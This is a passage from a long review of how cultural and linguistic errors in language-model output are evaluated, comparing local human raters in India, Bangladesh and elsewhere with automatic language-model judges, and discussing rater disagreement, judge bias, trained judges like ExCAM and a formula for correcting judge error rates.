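| Watts and colleagues | Answers in 10 languages | Native speakers on the project team | Researchers | Native speakers |
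| Bhat and colleagues | Answers in 11 languages | Native speakers, on topics from civil society groups | Researchers, advised by those groups | Native speakers |

### Workshops on generated images

The project by Qadri and colleagues gave participants the most control. It involved 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India, and had three stages:

1. Each participant wrote prompts about their own culture, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore.
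2. Participants commented on the resulting images alone. The researchers deliberately left it to them to decide what a good representation was.
3. Participants discussed the images in four-hour workshops and tried out new prompts.

The researchers then grouped the objections into the five dimensions that *JuICE* later adapted to text. Some objections were thin, such as the model's failure to draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower correctly, which anyone with a photograph could check. Others depended on knowing how people behave. A Pakistani participant objected to an image of women wearing jewellery at a press club, because women go there to protest and these women looked as if they were at a picnic.

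A comment by a woman from Kashmir is a good argument for letting participants set the criteria. She pointed out that Muslims are the majority in Kashmir, so a diverse set of pictures would include Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions, as well as women in hijabs. A developer might count more women in hijabs as an improvement in diversity, and a local rater who had to use that definition would give high scores to the wrong pictures.

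Participants often struggled to explain why an image was wrong, and some could only say that "there's a vibe". Qadri and colleagues take this as evidence that people can't put all their cultural knowledge into a rubric. Such vague answers are also less useful to developers, who don't know what to change if they learn only that a picture has the wrong vibe.

Being from the same country was not always enough to know a community's customs. A participant from Skardu, in northern Pakistan, described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz, with contests in which people try to break each other's eggs. Another participant had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi.

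The workshops are good evidence of what local people notice, but they had no comparison group of outsiders or language models, so they don't show how much of it other judges would miss. The findings are about images, and Qadri and colleagues leave open how the method should work for text.

### Stories about India

Bhagat and colleagues applied a similar approach to text, on a larger scale. They drew their seven categories of error from readers' comments on stories generated by GPT-4.

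| Category | Example from the stories |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken tikka, although meat there would offend worshippers |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for one person's wedding |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is "a staple in every South Indian household" |
| Oversimplification | The floor art at a Kolkata wedding is *rangoli*, the general Indian term, instead of the local *alpana* |
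| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur, where there is no desert |
| Linguistic error | *Phuphaji*, the husband of a father's sister, appears as an aunt |
| Logical error | A woman goes to a temple and meets the priest, Father Thomas |

In the main study, 108 annotators from 71 places in India each read five stories set in a place they knew well. Six models wrote the stories, some in English and some in one of 13 Indian languages. The annotators highlighted 2,925 errors in the 540 stories, an average of 5.42 per story.

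Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more errors than English ones, and stories in nine languages with less digital text had about four times as many. Most of this increase came from language mistakes. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in those nine languages, probably because the stories contained fewer cultural details to get wrong. The median story set in a place with fewer than 100,000 people also had one more error than the median story set in a city of over a million.

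A low error count can also mean that a story is bland. Llama 3.3 averaged fewer errors per story than Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.5 against 3.9), but its stories mentioned fewer culturally specific items on average (46 against 87) and misrepresented a larger share of them (8.6% against 4.5%). Readers rated Gemini's stories 4.1 out of 5 for how easy they were to relate to, compared with 3.3 for Llama's.

The main weakness is that only one person annotated each story. In *JuICE*, people confirmed about three quarters of each other's marks, so a second reader would probably have rejected some of the 5.42 errors per story and added others. The prompts also gave the models little more than a topic and a place name, and more detailed ones might have led to fewer errors.

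### PARIKSHA and the first large comparison with a judge

In 2024, Watts and colleagues compared local readers with an automatic judge, which neither of those projects did. They tested 30 models, now long out of date, with up to 20 models per language and 20 questions in each of 10 Indian languages. Half the questions were about health or money and half were about culture, such as why a Telugu woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child.

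The raters worked for Karya, an Indian company that offers paid digital work to people in rural and low-income communities. They used their phones to compare pairs of answers or to score single answers for language, quality and hallucination. Three people judged each item, for a total of about 90,000 human judgements, and GPT-4 judged the same items.

The table shows agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The GPT-4 rows compare GPT-4's verdict with the combined verdict of the three people.

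| Agreement | Cultural questions | Health and finance questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs: between humans | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Pairs: GPT-4 and humans | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Single answers: between humans | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Single answers: GPT-4 and humans | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

When judging pairs of answers, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with each other. When judging single answers to cultural questions, it agreed with people only about half as much as they agreed with each other. The cultural questions were not much harder for people to agree on, since human agreement on single answers was only 0.02 lower than for health and finance. The comparison also favours GPT-4, because the combined verdict of three people should be more reliable than one person's.

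Rankings of whole models agreed better, with an average tau of 0.76 for pairs and 0.65 for single answers. Bengali had the lowest agreement in both formats, at 0.66 and 0.43.

Watts and colleagues don't give a separate kappa for hallucination, but they report that GPT-4 often overlooked it. When human raters had marked both answers in a pair as hallucinated, GPT-4 still chose a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. Readers can also use the published scores for single answers to count how many of each model's 200 answers were rated free of hallucination.

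| Model that wrote the answers | Passed by humans | Passed by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 164 | 200 |
| GPT-4o | 147 | 200 |
| GPT-4 | 104 | 199 |
| Llama 3 8B | 86 | 177 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57 | 177 |

GPT-4 approved all but one of its own answers, though it approved answers from GPT-4o and the larger Llama just as often. Part of the gap probably comes from the instructions. The guidelines told people to mark any answer that contained gibberish or even one incorrect statement. GPT-4's prompt defined hallucination mainly as a departure from the input, which here was only a question, and an invented fact about Telugu customs may not contradict the question. People were therefore checking factuality, while GPT-4 was mostly checking faithfulness to the input. The raters could also search the web, which they said made the task slower.

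### How Samiksha works

Samiksha, whose name comes from a Sanskrit word for a thorough review, is a much larger successor to PARIKSHA. Karya, Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project ran it together, and communities had more influence on its content:

1. The researchers interviewed 14 civil society groups that work on health, law, education or finance. Half of the groups already ran chatbots and could describe what people ask them.
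2. Native speakers used the topics from these interviews to write questions they might really ask. Language experts rejected any that were too general or sounded like a textbook.
3. Seventeen models answered the resulting 23,785 questions, which were in ten Indian languages and Indian English.
4. Native speakers made about 150,000 assessments of answers from 14 of the models. They scored some answers singly and compared others in pairs.
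5. Four open-weight models, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and Sarvam-M, made more than a million assessments by the same criteria.

One question came from a woman who couldn't speak freely with her gynaecologist because the doctor was telling her mother everything. She wanted to change doctors without making things awkward. The question has no reference answer, and a good reply depends on how families in her community handle such matters.

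When raters scored an answer singly, they gave it 1 to 3 points on each of four criteria:

score = (content + language + trust + local knowledge) / 4

For content and language, an answer earned 3 points if the rater found no problems, 2 for one problem and 1 for two or more. The trust score was 3 if the rater would trust the answer completely, 2 if they would check it first and 1 if they would want an expert to check it.

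In the pilot study *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), 23 native speakers evaluated answers about health. Those without medical training found it hard to judge whether an answer was correct, so a criterion for trust replaced the one for factual accuracy. This made the task manageable, but the scores no longer measure hallucination directly, since a false but convincing answer about diabetes could get full marks for trust.

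### What Samiksha's raters noticed

The models differed most on the local knowledge criterion, with 0.30 points between the best and the worst. Some of the clearest failures were in Bengali, which people speak in both India and Bangladesh. The questions came from India, but one answer about whether it was safe to pay an electricity bill online recommended the Bangladeshi payment services bKash, Nagad and Rocket. Another, about paid leave for training, was based on Bangladeshi labour law. A third, about returning a dress in the wrong size, mixed up the two countries' rules.

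The first two answers might have been right for someone in Dhaka. The models had no information about where the user lived, so their error is more excusable than the arithmetic problems priced in taka that Suchdev and Lovato found, where the prompt had named India. Bhat and colleagues suggest that it would have been better to ask the user.

Other answers were accurate but of little use. A Kannada speaker asked how insurance helps farmers when the rains fail or livestock die. The answer described the benefits of insurance without naming any government scheme or explaining who could apply.

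The researchers also discussed answers with 11 experts from civil society groups, who noticed different problems. One from Nagaland, in the far north-east, said the models recommended courses in digital technology, while many young people there move to big cities to train for beauty and spa work. Health experts objected to answers that mentioned yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because people who fear a diagnosis might choose the remedy and delay treatment.

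### The GPT-5 paradox

Kendall's tau between the human and automatic rankings was only 0.27. The rankings differed most on GPT-5, a discrepancy Bhat and colleagues call the "GPT-5 paradox".

| Who judged | Format | GPT-5's rank | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judges | Single answers | 1st | GPT-5 |
| Language-model judges | Pairs | 1st | GPT-5 |
| Humans | Single answers | Last of 14 | Qwen3-235B |
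| Humans | Pairs | 2nd of 14 | Gemma 3 27B |

GPT-5 alone has a large effect on tau. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and a tau of 0.27 means the two rankings put about 58 pairs in the same order and 33 in opposite orders. If one ranking has GPT-5 first and the other has it last, 13 of the 33 reversals involve GPT-5. In that case, tau would be about 0.49 without it. With only 14 models, a tau of 0.27 is also low enough to arise by chance between unrelated rankings.

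Bhat and colleagues suspect that the judges favour something in the way GPT-5 writes. None of the four judges comes from OpenAI, so this can't be a simple preference for their own output. Bias may still play a part, but human raters who saw answers side by side also preferred GPT-5 to almost every other model, and ranked it first in Kannada and Telugu. The judges' high rating of GPT-5 is therefore much closer to this human ranking than to the other one, and the paradox arises partly because two ways of asking people gave different results.

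The single scores were also very close together. Qwen3-235B averaged 2.68 and GPT-5 about 2.43. Because the score averages four criteria, this gap of 0.25 equals one point on one criterion in every answer. Neighbouring models were only about 0.02 apart on average, so a model could move up a place if raters gave it one more point on one criterion in one of every 13 answers. Each model had at least about 1,000 graded answers, so the gap between first and last is unlikely to be chance, but the exact order of the models in between means little.

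The scores may be so close because people grade generously when they see one answer at a time. The average was 2.57 out of 3, yet in the paired comparisons, raters chose "both bad" 23.8% of the time and "both good" only 0.6%.

The scoring rules may have lowered GPT-5's scores in particular. Raters gave low marks to answers that were wordy, full of jargon and abbreviations, and not specific enough to India. An answer that is too long loses as many points for content as one that doesn't fully answer the question. In a direct comparison, a rater might still prefer a long, complete answer to a short, incomplete one. Comparing how raters judged the same answers singly and in pairs would test this explanation.

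The judges also lacked information that every human rater had. Their prompts included the language and the subject but not the user's country, so nothing in them showed that bKash was useless to the person asking. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could not be expected to assess cultural relevance properly, and kept the criterion only to match the human evaluation. The judges' average score for it was 2.72, the highest for any criterion. The low tau is therefore a reason for caution about using judges in this way, but it doesn't show how well they would do if their prompts included the user's country.

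The judges agreed with each other on 92% of the paired comparisons, but their agreement did not show whether they were right. In a later test, the researchers gave Sarvam-M examples of human grading. Its ranking then moved closer to the human one, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth.

### Money, time and coverage

Paying raters in India costs relatively little. Watts and colleagues report that workers earned 10 rupees per item and spent about five minutes on each. For 90,000 judgements, this comes to about 900,000 rupees, or $11,000 at the time, and 7,500 hours of work. The totals may be lower if the three scores for a single answer counted as one item. Bhagat and colleagues paid 1,000 rupees for two hours, about four times as much per hour. At that rate, the same work would have cost about $45,000.

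These sums exclude much of the work. For Samiksha, language experts translated the training material into every language and checked the questions, while coordinators answered the workers' queries. The civil society groups were not paid for their interviews. Detailed feedback also takes time. Raters in the pilot had to record a spoken explanation for every criterion and found this so slow that Samiksha then required one only for local knowledge.

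Grading can be quick once a workforce exists. According to Karya's *Evaluating Multilingual LLMs at Scale*, the company completed one of the largest multilingual human evaluations for Microsoft Research within three weeks. That is fast enough to compare finished models, but too slow for a developer who wants to test a new version every day.

Human rating is hard to extend to every answer and every community. Human raters scored 31,898 individual answers in Samiksha, just under a tenth of what the 14 models would produce if each answered every question. The judges scored almost all the answers from all 17 models. The project also covers only 10 of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, and each language is spoken by many communities with different customs. The workshops of Qadri and colleagues reached far fewer people and produced transcripts that researchers had to interpret by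 hand. Qadri and colleagues accept that such methods are difficult to scale, but argue that a developer who insists on one measure for every society will miss the differences that matter to people in each society.

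## When human raters disagree or err

If local readers are the standard for thick errors, a developer needs to know what to do when they disagree. Suppose one Bangladeshi reader objects to the coffee shop and another doesn't. One of them may lack a fact, such as how common coffee shops are in the town where the story takes place. The reader who didn't object may have overlooked the coffee shop. Or both may have noticed it but hold different norms, perhaps because one meets friends in coffee shops every week.

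Each cause of disagreement or error needs a different response. A rater who lacks a fact needs a source or an expert, and asking ten people who don't know whether a treatment is safe is little better than asking one. This is why Samiksha asked raters whether they trusted an answer rather than whether it was correct.

### What a majority vote can repair

A majority vote works best against lapses of attention, because raters tend to have them at different moments. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The real gain is usually smaller. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online raters checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six raised this only to 80.6%. The raters must have shared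 many of their mistakes, probably because some sentences were hard for almost everyone.

Majority voting also fails when most people miss an error. In *JuICE*, one reader found about 24% of the validated errors in an answer. If three such readers worked independently and an error counted only when two of them marked it, they would catch about 15%. If one mark were enough, they would catch 56%, though with more false alarms. It is therefore better to collect everyone's marks and have other people check them, as *JuICE* did.

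A vote can't settle a difference in norms. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality and people in mainland China associate with fresh, reliable meals. A panel of three Americans and two Chinese people would probably vote that such a meal looks poor, and replacing one of the Americans with a Chinese rater would probably reverse the result. A larger panel would give a more stable result, but it would still depend on whom the researchers recruited.

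### Telling a mistake from a different view

Raters can sometimes work out for themselves whether a disagreement comes from an error. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this on 500 pairs of English sentences that earlier raters had disagreed about. Four raters decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if a rater rejected their own explanation for it and no one else had defended it successfully.

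Raters withdrew at least one label in this way on 188 of the 500 pairs. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of raters. It reached 0.69 when a label instead needed approval from at least two of the other three raters. Even then, the pairs averaged 1.28 acceptable labels each, so some of the disagreement was genuine.

The same procedure could work for cultural errors, but approval by other raters would be risky there. Raters from Lahore and Karachi, for example, could easily have rejected what the workshop participant from Skardu knew about Nauroz. Asking people to reconsider their own marks doesn't carry this risk.

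### Two sets of summaries judged again

Human labels can be wrong even on questions of fact. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two collections of news summaries that researchers use to test hallucination detectors. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each summary against its article, gave a reason and marked any unsupported words. When the models and the original human label didn't all agree, two adjudicators decided.

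| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 235 | 1,600 |
| Summaries in dispute | 41 | 242 |
| Disputed summaries judged again | 41 | 100 |
| Agreement of both models and the human label, before | 82.55% | 84.75% |
| The same, after | 88.93% | about 92.37% |
| Adjudicators sided with both models against the label | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |

The rise in agreement is weak evidence by itself because the adjudicators looked only at disputed cases, so agreement could not fall. The second SummEval figure is also an estimate, which assumes that the 142 disputed summaries nobody judged again would have given similar results to the first 100.

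The last row covers SummEval, which labels a summary as consistent only if three experts all gave it full marks. The adjudicators re-judged 34 summaries that the experts had passed and both models had faulted, and found a hallucination in every one. The experts appear to have missed these errors, but the adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the original label and the models' reasons before deciding. If they still disagreed after discussion, the two models' verdicts counted as two of the five votes.

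The published percentages let us check how closely the adjudicators followed the models' marks. At least one model had marked a fault in 101 of the 141 summaries, and the adjudicators found a hallucination in 94 of these. They found a hallucination in 13 of the other 40, where only the original label indicated a fault. The models may have been right nearly every time, since it is easy to confirm a fault once someone has pointed it out. The adjudicators may also have been too ready to accept a fault that came with a reason. Atasoy and colleagues think the reasons and marked words can influence decisions.

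In a blind test reported in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two of the paper's authors re-judged disputed cases from four datasets without seeing the original labels or the models' verdicts. They sided with the models in about 84 of 182 disputes (46%), compared with 83% in the study by Atasoy and colleagues. The models were older and the texts were different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of seeing the reasons. Still, the test confirms that 6% to 21% of the original labels in its samples were wrong.

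Jain and colleagues tested how help from their AI fact-checker affected raters' accuracy on the sentences where the fact-checker was least sure. When raters saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose from 71% to 86% where the verdict was right, but fell significantly where it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose to 79% where the fact-checker's verdict was right and didn't fall where it was wrong.

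Suggestions can also sway people when there is no source to check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label themes in conversations about vaccines and local problems. Without help, a majority vote of five raters included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen for the vaccine conversations. When raters saw GPT-4's suggestions first, this rose to between 81% and 87%. Grading GPT-4 against the assisted labels would have raised its F1 from 0.47 to 0.79 with no change in its output.

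The models' marks may have swayed readers in *JuICE* too, where people confirmed many cultural errors that only a model had found.

### What researchers report about their raters

Readers of a study often can't tell which of these problems affected its human ratings. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 27 gave no figure for agreement between raters, 12 didn't report who the raters were, and 37 didn't report the raters' pay. More than 60% mentioned no quality checks, such as a pilot or a training session. Only eight reported all ten details the survey looked for.

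The definitions were sometimes unclear too. One set of instructions reserved the best score for answers with "no stuff that is not factual". Only seven evaluations checked answers against outside knowledge. Most compared the output with its source, so they measured faithfulness rather than factuality.

Among the evaluations that reported agreement, 20 had high agreement, 15 medium and only two low. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers with low figures left them out for fear of rejection. They argue that low agreement can reflect a subjective task rather than careless work. Their own survey gives no agreement figure either, because usually one author read each paper, though two of them later rechecked the results. In a study with a single rater, such as CAB-Igbo, there is no agreement to calculate.

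### Raters in 12 countries

In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) collected ratings on questions about model behaviour where people's norms are likely to differ, such as whether helping with a practical task based on a delusion counts as endorsing the delusion. In one case, a user in the Philippines wants to keep a record of visits and symptoms because of *usog*, a folk explanation of illness. The model names medical causes first, then helps with the record. Raters decided whether the model had shown the behaviour fully, partly or not at all.

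Five people in each of 12 national groups rated 31 such cases, giving 1,860 labels. The cases covered 11 general questions. All 12 groups gave the same majority answer to only one of them, and on at least four, some groups answered yes and others no. Raters from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the others about cases that invoked a stereotype.

These results probably overstate the differences between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a separate version of each case for each country, so a stricter answer may reflect a worse example rather than a stricter norm. Each majority also rested on only about 14 labels. If each country's majority had an 80% chance of matching a shared worldwide view, all 12 would match on only 7% of questions (0.8¹²).

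People from the same country often disagreed too. Kappa within countries ranged from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France, and was 0.28 overall. The two best language-model judges agreed with the majority labels at a kappa of 0.63, and judges did best in countries where people agreed most. This pattern is partly unavoidable, because a judge can't reliably match a majority that changes with the panel. If five French raters split three to two, another five might well split the other way. Low agreement with such a majority is therefore poor evidence that the judge misunderstands France.

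### American and Chinese raters

*Jury Duty* has a better design for comparing norms, because both groups rated the same items. Lee and colleagues generated 313 pairs of images of food, fashion and architecture. In each pair, one image was typical of the United States and the other of mainland China. Five American and five Chinese raters answered a question about each image on a scale from 1 to 5.

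Agreement was high within each group, with an alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese raters. The correlation between the groups was −0.12, and their average ratings of an image differed by 1.77 points. Both groups recognised which country an image belonged to, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The correlation doesn't show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general, because the researchers had looked for questions that would divide them. Even so, both groups gave high ratings to 227 of the 626 images and low ratings to another 39.

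Six language models that can read images, three American and three Chinese, then rated the same images. The table shows how many points their ratings were from each group's.

| Images | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Overall, the judges were closer to the Chinese raters, but much of this comes from leniency, and a judge that gave every image a 4 would produce much the same table. The judges gave a 1 or 2 in only 6% to 16% of cases, while the American raters disliked many of the Chinese images.

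Changing the prompt helped only a little. Asking in Chinese instead of English made almost no difference. Telling the judges to answer as an American or a Chinese person had more effect. When this persona matched the culture in the image, the judges were on average 0.81 points away from that culture's raters, compared with 1.09 when it didn't. But on Chinese images, five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese view even when told to answer as an American. Showing the judges five rated examples moved them further from the American raters, whichever group had rated the examples.

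Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges have a cultural leaning and also tend to avoid low scores. The evidence for a separate cultural leaning is less clear, because judges given an American persona still tended to avoid low scores. When American raters had scored an image 2 or lower, these judges gave it a 1 or 2 only about a quarter of the time.

### Who counts as local

Every figure for agreement with local people depends on how the researchers chose them, and their rules differ a lot.

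| Study | Who counted as local |
|---|---|
| *JuICE* | Native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country |
| Ayad and colleagues | People with a national or ethnic tie to the country |
| Lee and colleagues | People aged 24 to 30 who identified with the culture, spoke its language and spent at least 10 hours a week on its social media |

Under the rule in *CuBEs*, someone of Nigerian descent who grew up in London could count as Nigerian. Such a person may know family customs well but not what a bus ride in Lagos is like. The raters in *Jury Duty* were young, familiar with both cultures and recruited through university groups. Lee and colleagues think people who knew only one of the cultures would have disagreed even more. Older or rural raters might also have viewed convenience-store food differently.

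Class can matter as much as country. Filipino reviewers thought the hospital advice was too expensive for many families, but it might seem obvious to a wealthy family in Manila. Ayad and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one culture hides differences of class, gender, religion and ethnicity.

Loose rules have a drawback, because outsiders seem to accept stereotypes more readily. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 65,000 image judgements from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. Outsiders often accepted rural scenes with basic infrastructure as representative of Africa or Southeast Asia when people living there did not. When the stereotype was a plate of meat and potatoes, it was Europeans who objected. People from the region shown were more willing than outsiders to accept ordinary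 things, such as a bag with no traditional pattern.

The study supports this more with examples and comments than with a single measurement, and the overall ratings of generated images were mixed. It also defines regions as whole continents or close to it, so a Kenyan counted as local for a picture of Morocco. Locals could disagree even about photographs from their own region, including whether an object was a cooking pot. Hall and colleagues recommend asking both insiders and outsiders, since a picture that only outsiders find typical is probably a stereotype.

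### Alternatives to a single right answer

Suppose five Americans rate a convenience-store meal 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, and five Chinese raters give it 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The overall average is 3, a rating that nobody gave. A judge that answers 3 would match the overall average but be 1.4 points away from each group's average.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. This works well when the groups are known in advance and their members agree with each other, as in their study, but badly for the French raters in *CuBEs*, whose majority hardly represents them. Smaller groups would help but cost more. The final round of ratings in *CuBEs* cost about $3,000 for 60 people, so dividing each country into two age groups and three income levels, with five people in each combination, would take 360 people and about $18,000.

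Another option is to keep all the labels and report, for example, that 60% of raters accepted a scene and 40% rejected it. This preserves minority views without requiring researchers to decide which groups matter. But it also preserves mistakes, and raters in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues later withdrew many of their labels. Researchers would be sensible to let raters reconsider their answers before treating the split as a difference of opinion. They would also need to record who gave each label, because a 60–40 split between two regions needs a different response from the same split within one town.

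Experts are the best choice when the problem is missing facts. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, ordinary online workers agreed with one another hardly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.07), while the two experts reached 0.49 on the disputed cases before discussion and 0.85 after it. But experts can't decide which of two norms should apply. A scholar of Chinese food could explain why the two groups see the same meal differently, but the developer would still have to choose whose reaction matters. For an advertisement in Shanghai, that is presumably the Chinese group's, while an app for both countries may need two versions.

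## Combining human ratings with automatic judges

A developer who has decided whose reactions count still can't ask those people about every answer. One compromise is to collect a modest number of local ratings and use them to make a language-model judge reliable enough to grade the rest. Researchers have tried putting human judgements into the judge's prompt and training the judge on them. A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and use the ratings to estimate the error in its totals.

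### Definitions and examples in the prompt

The easiest way to improve an automatic judge is to give it a better prompt. The judges in *JuICE* missed many errors when the prompt simply asked for cultural and linguistic mistakes, so the researchers tested more detailed prompts, mainly on Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in their comparison. Some prompts defined seven types of error. Others contained 16 sample paragraphs: two for each error type, with the errors marked, and two with no errors. The table shows averages over four runs with different prompt wording.

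| Added to the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.598 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Examples of thin errors only | 0.580 | 0.339 | 0.426 |
| Examples of all types | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.435 |
| Definitions | 0.549 | 0.367 | 0.438 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.441 |

With both definitions and examples, recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. Precision fell, so F1 hardly changed. The standard deviation of F1 across runs was about 0.02, so a gain of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

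These figures imply that, for every 1,000 validated errors, the guided judge found about 45 more of them and made about 125 more false marks. A developer who has people check every mark might accept that, especially since some of the "false" marks are probably real errors that the readers overlooked. For a developer who wants to use the judge without human checks, the extra false marks outweigh the extra errors found.

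The choice of examples seems to matter. When the prompt showed only thin errors, recall fell in four of the five thick categories, possibly because the judge treated the examples as a description of what to look for. The overall drop was tiny, but the result is a reason not to build a prompt only from errors that are easy to look up.

The researchers also ran two stronger judges, once for each prompt. Averaged over the guided prompts, recall on thick cultural errors rose by 12 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 for Gemini 3 Flash. Precision fell by about 4 points for both, and F1 fell slightly.

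The researchers think guidance gets a judge to apply knowledge it already has. But this doesn't explain why Gemma's recall rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on English answers about Bangladesh and only from 0.20 to 0.21 on those about the United States, which a model presumably knows more about.

### Examples of human grading

Bhat and colleagues gave two of Samiksha's judges examples of answers that people had graded. The examples were in the same language and on the same subject as the answer to be judged, and came only from cases where two raters had fully agreed.

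For Sarvam-M, Kendall's tau with the human ranking rose by 80%, and the p-value fell from above 0.19 to 0.0138. With 14 models, these figures are consistent with tau rising from about 0.27 to about 0.49. That would mean the judge ordered 68 of the 91 pairs of models as people did, up from 58. Qwen3-235B was already closer to the human ranking, and Bhat and colleagues describe its gain as incremental.

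Much of Sarvam-M's improvement probably comes from GPT-5, which people had ranked last. GPT-5's fall from first to sixth place could explain up to five of the ten additional pairs. The result is also about ranking whole models, and a judge can get better at that without finding more of the errors in any one answer.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses Samiksha's health questions to compare giving a judge examples in the prompt with training it further on human ratings. It excludes the training questions from the test because a judge could otherwise score well by repeating people's ratings of those questions.

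In *SAJA*, Kola, Sharma and colleagues keep the prompt simple and adjust the judge's scores in a small calibration layer outside the judge. This could help when a judge is consistently too generous or too strict. Each community would need its own adjustment, though, since the judges of the African stories erred in different directions for different communities. Adjusting the scores also cannot reveal an error that had no effect on the judge's output.

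### ExCAM, a judge trained on inserted errors

Training a judge to find cultural errors takes thousands of marked examples, far more than most projects can collect from local readers. Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ExCAM*, produced them from existing data:

1. They took items from nine cultural datasets that people had checked, including BLEnD and CulturalBench, and assumed that these items had no errors.
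2. They rewrote each item as an instruction and an output. A question about China's most important family holiday became an instruction, and the right option, Lunar New Year, became the output.
3. They made faulty copies. If the dataset had wrong options, they used one, such as Christmas. Otherwise a language model inserted an error, such as a claim that Bengali and Urdu hardly differed until the 14th century.
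4. They trained two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Phi-3, to write an error report on each pair. For every error, the report gives the words concerned, the type, the severity and an explanation.
5. A program turns the report into a score by subtracting 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one.

The resulting collection has about 18,800 items without errors and 20,500 with errors. On a test with equal numbers of each, the trained Gemma model correctly judged whether an item had an error 80% of the time, up from 66% before training. The best of the other untrained open models reached 68%.

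Leiter and colleagues compared ExCAM with GPT-5 on 900 items, 100 from each of nine datasets. ExCAM did significantly better on six. GPT-5 did better only on CaLMQA, a set of long answers in many languages. CaLMQA is also one of the datasets most similar to the stories and advice in *JuICE*.

The researchers tested whether the training carried over to new material by training more versions, each with one dataset omitted, and testing each version on the omitted dataset. ExCAM beat all the untrained open models on six of the nine datasets, and the lead was statistically significant on four. On EPIC, which tests whether a model can identify what people from a given country would find ironic, it did no better than guessing.

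### Why inserted errors may be easier to find

The held-out datasets contained errors created in the same two ways as those in the training data. They therefore test whether ExCAM can handle new topics and formats, but not whether it can find the errors that models make without being asked to.

Natural errors are probably harder for judges to catch for two reasons. A model told to insert an error can usually produce the correct version, and a similar model acting as judge may be able to as well. When a model puts a Bangladeshi character in a coffee shop unprompted, the judge may share the weakness that caused the mistake. Models inserting errors were also told to change particular points without altering the text's length or structure, which produces many wrong details but few omissions. Judges in *JuICE* missed omissions most often.

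The way people checked the inserted errors also suggests that many of them were superficial. Four annotators reviewed 100 items, with the original text next to the altered version. If they didn't know a culture, they looked for reliable sources online. For 94% of the 80 English items, all three annotators who read the item agreed that it contained a cultural error. This is good evidence that the errors were real, but errors that outsiders can confirm with a web search don't require a local reader to notice them.

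The annotators were less sure about severity. A majority agreed with 96% of the "major" labels but only 51% of the "minor" ones, so the difference between a 1-point and a 5-point penalty may mean little.

Language models wrote some of the items treated as error-free, and the human checks may have missed thick errors in them. If so, the training taught ExCAM to accept those errors. For questions from opinion surveys, a country's most common answer counted as correct and minority views counted as errors. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that this may overvalue majority opinion and that the errors they inserted may not match real ones.

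ExCAM's flags also look more reliable in this test than they would be where errors are rare, because half the test items are faulty. On items made from wrong answer options, the Gemma version caught 72% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 13% of the sound ones. At those rates, about 85% of its flags would be right in a balanced test, but only 38% would be right if 10% of items were faulty.

### Correcting the total

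A judge that misses many errors can still help to estimate how common they are, if a developer knows how often it goes wrong. Local readers check a random sample of answers, and the developer compares their verdicts with the judge's. Let r be the share of faulty answers that the judge catches and f the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. If the true share of faulty answers is p, the judge flags a share q:

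q = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

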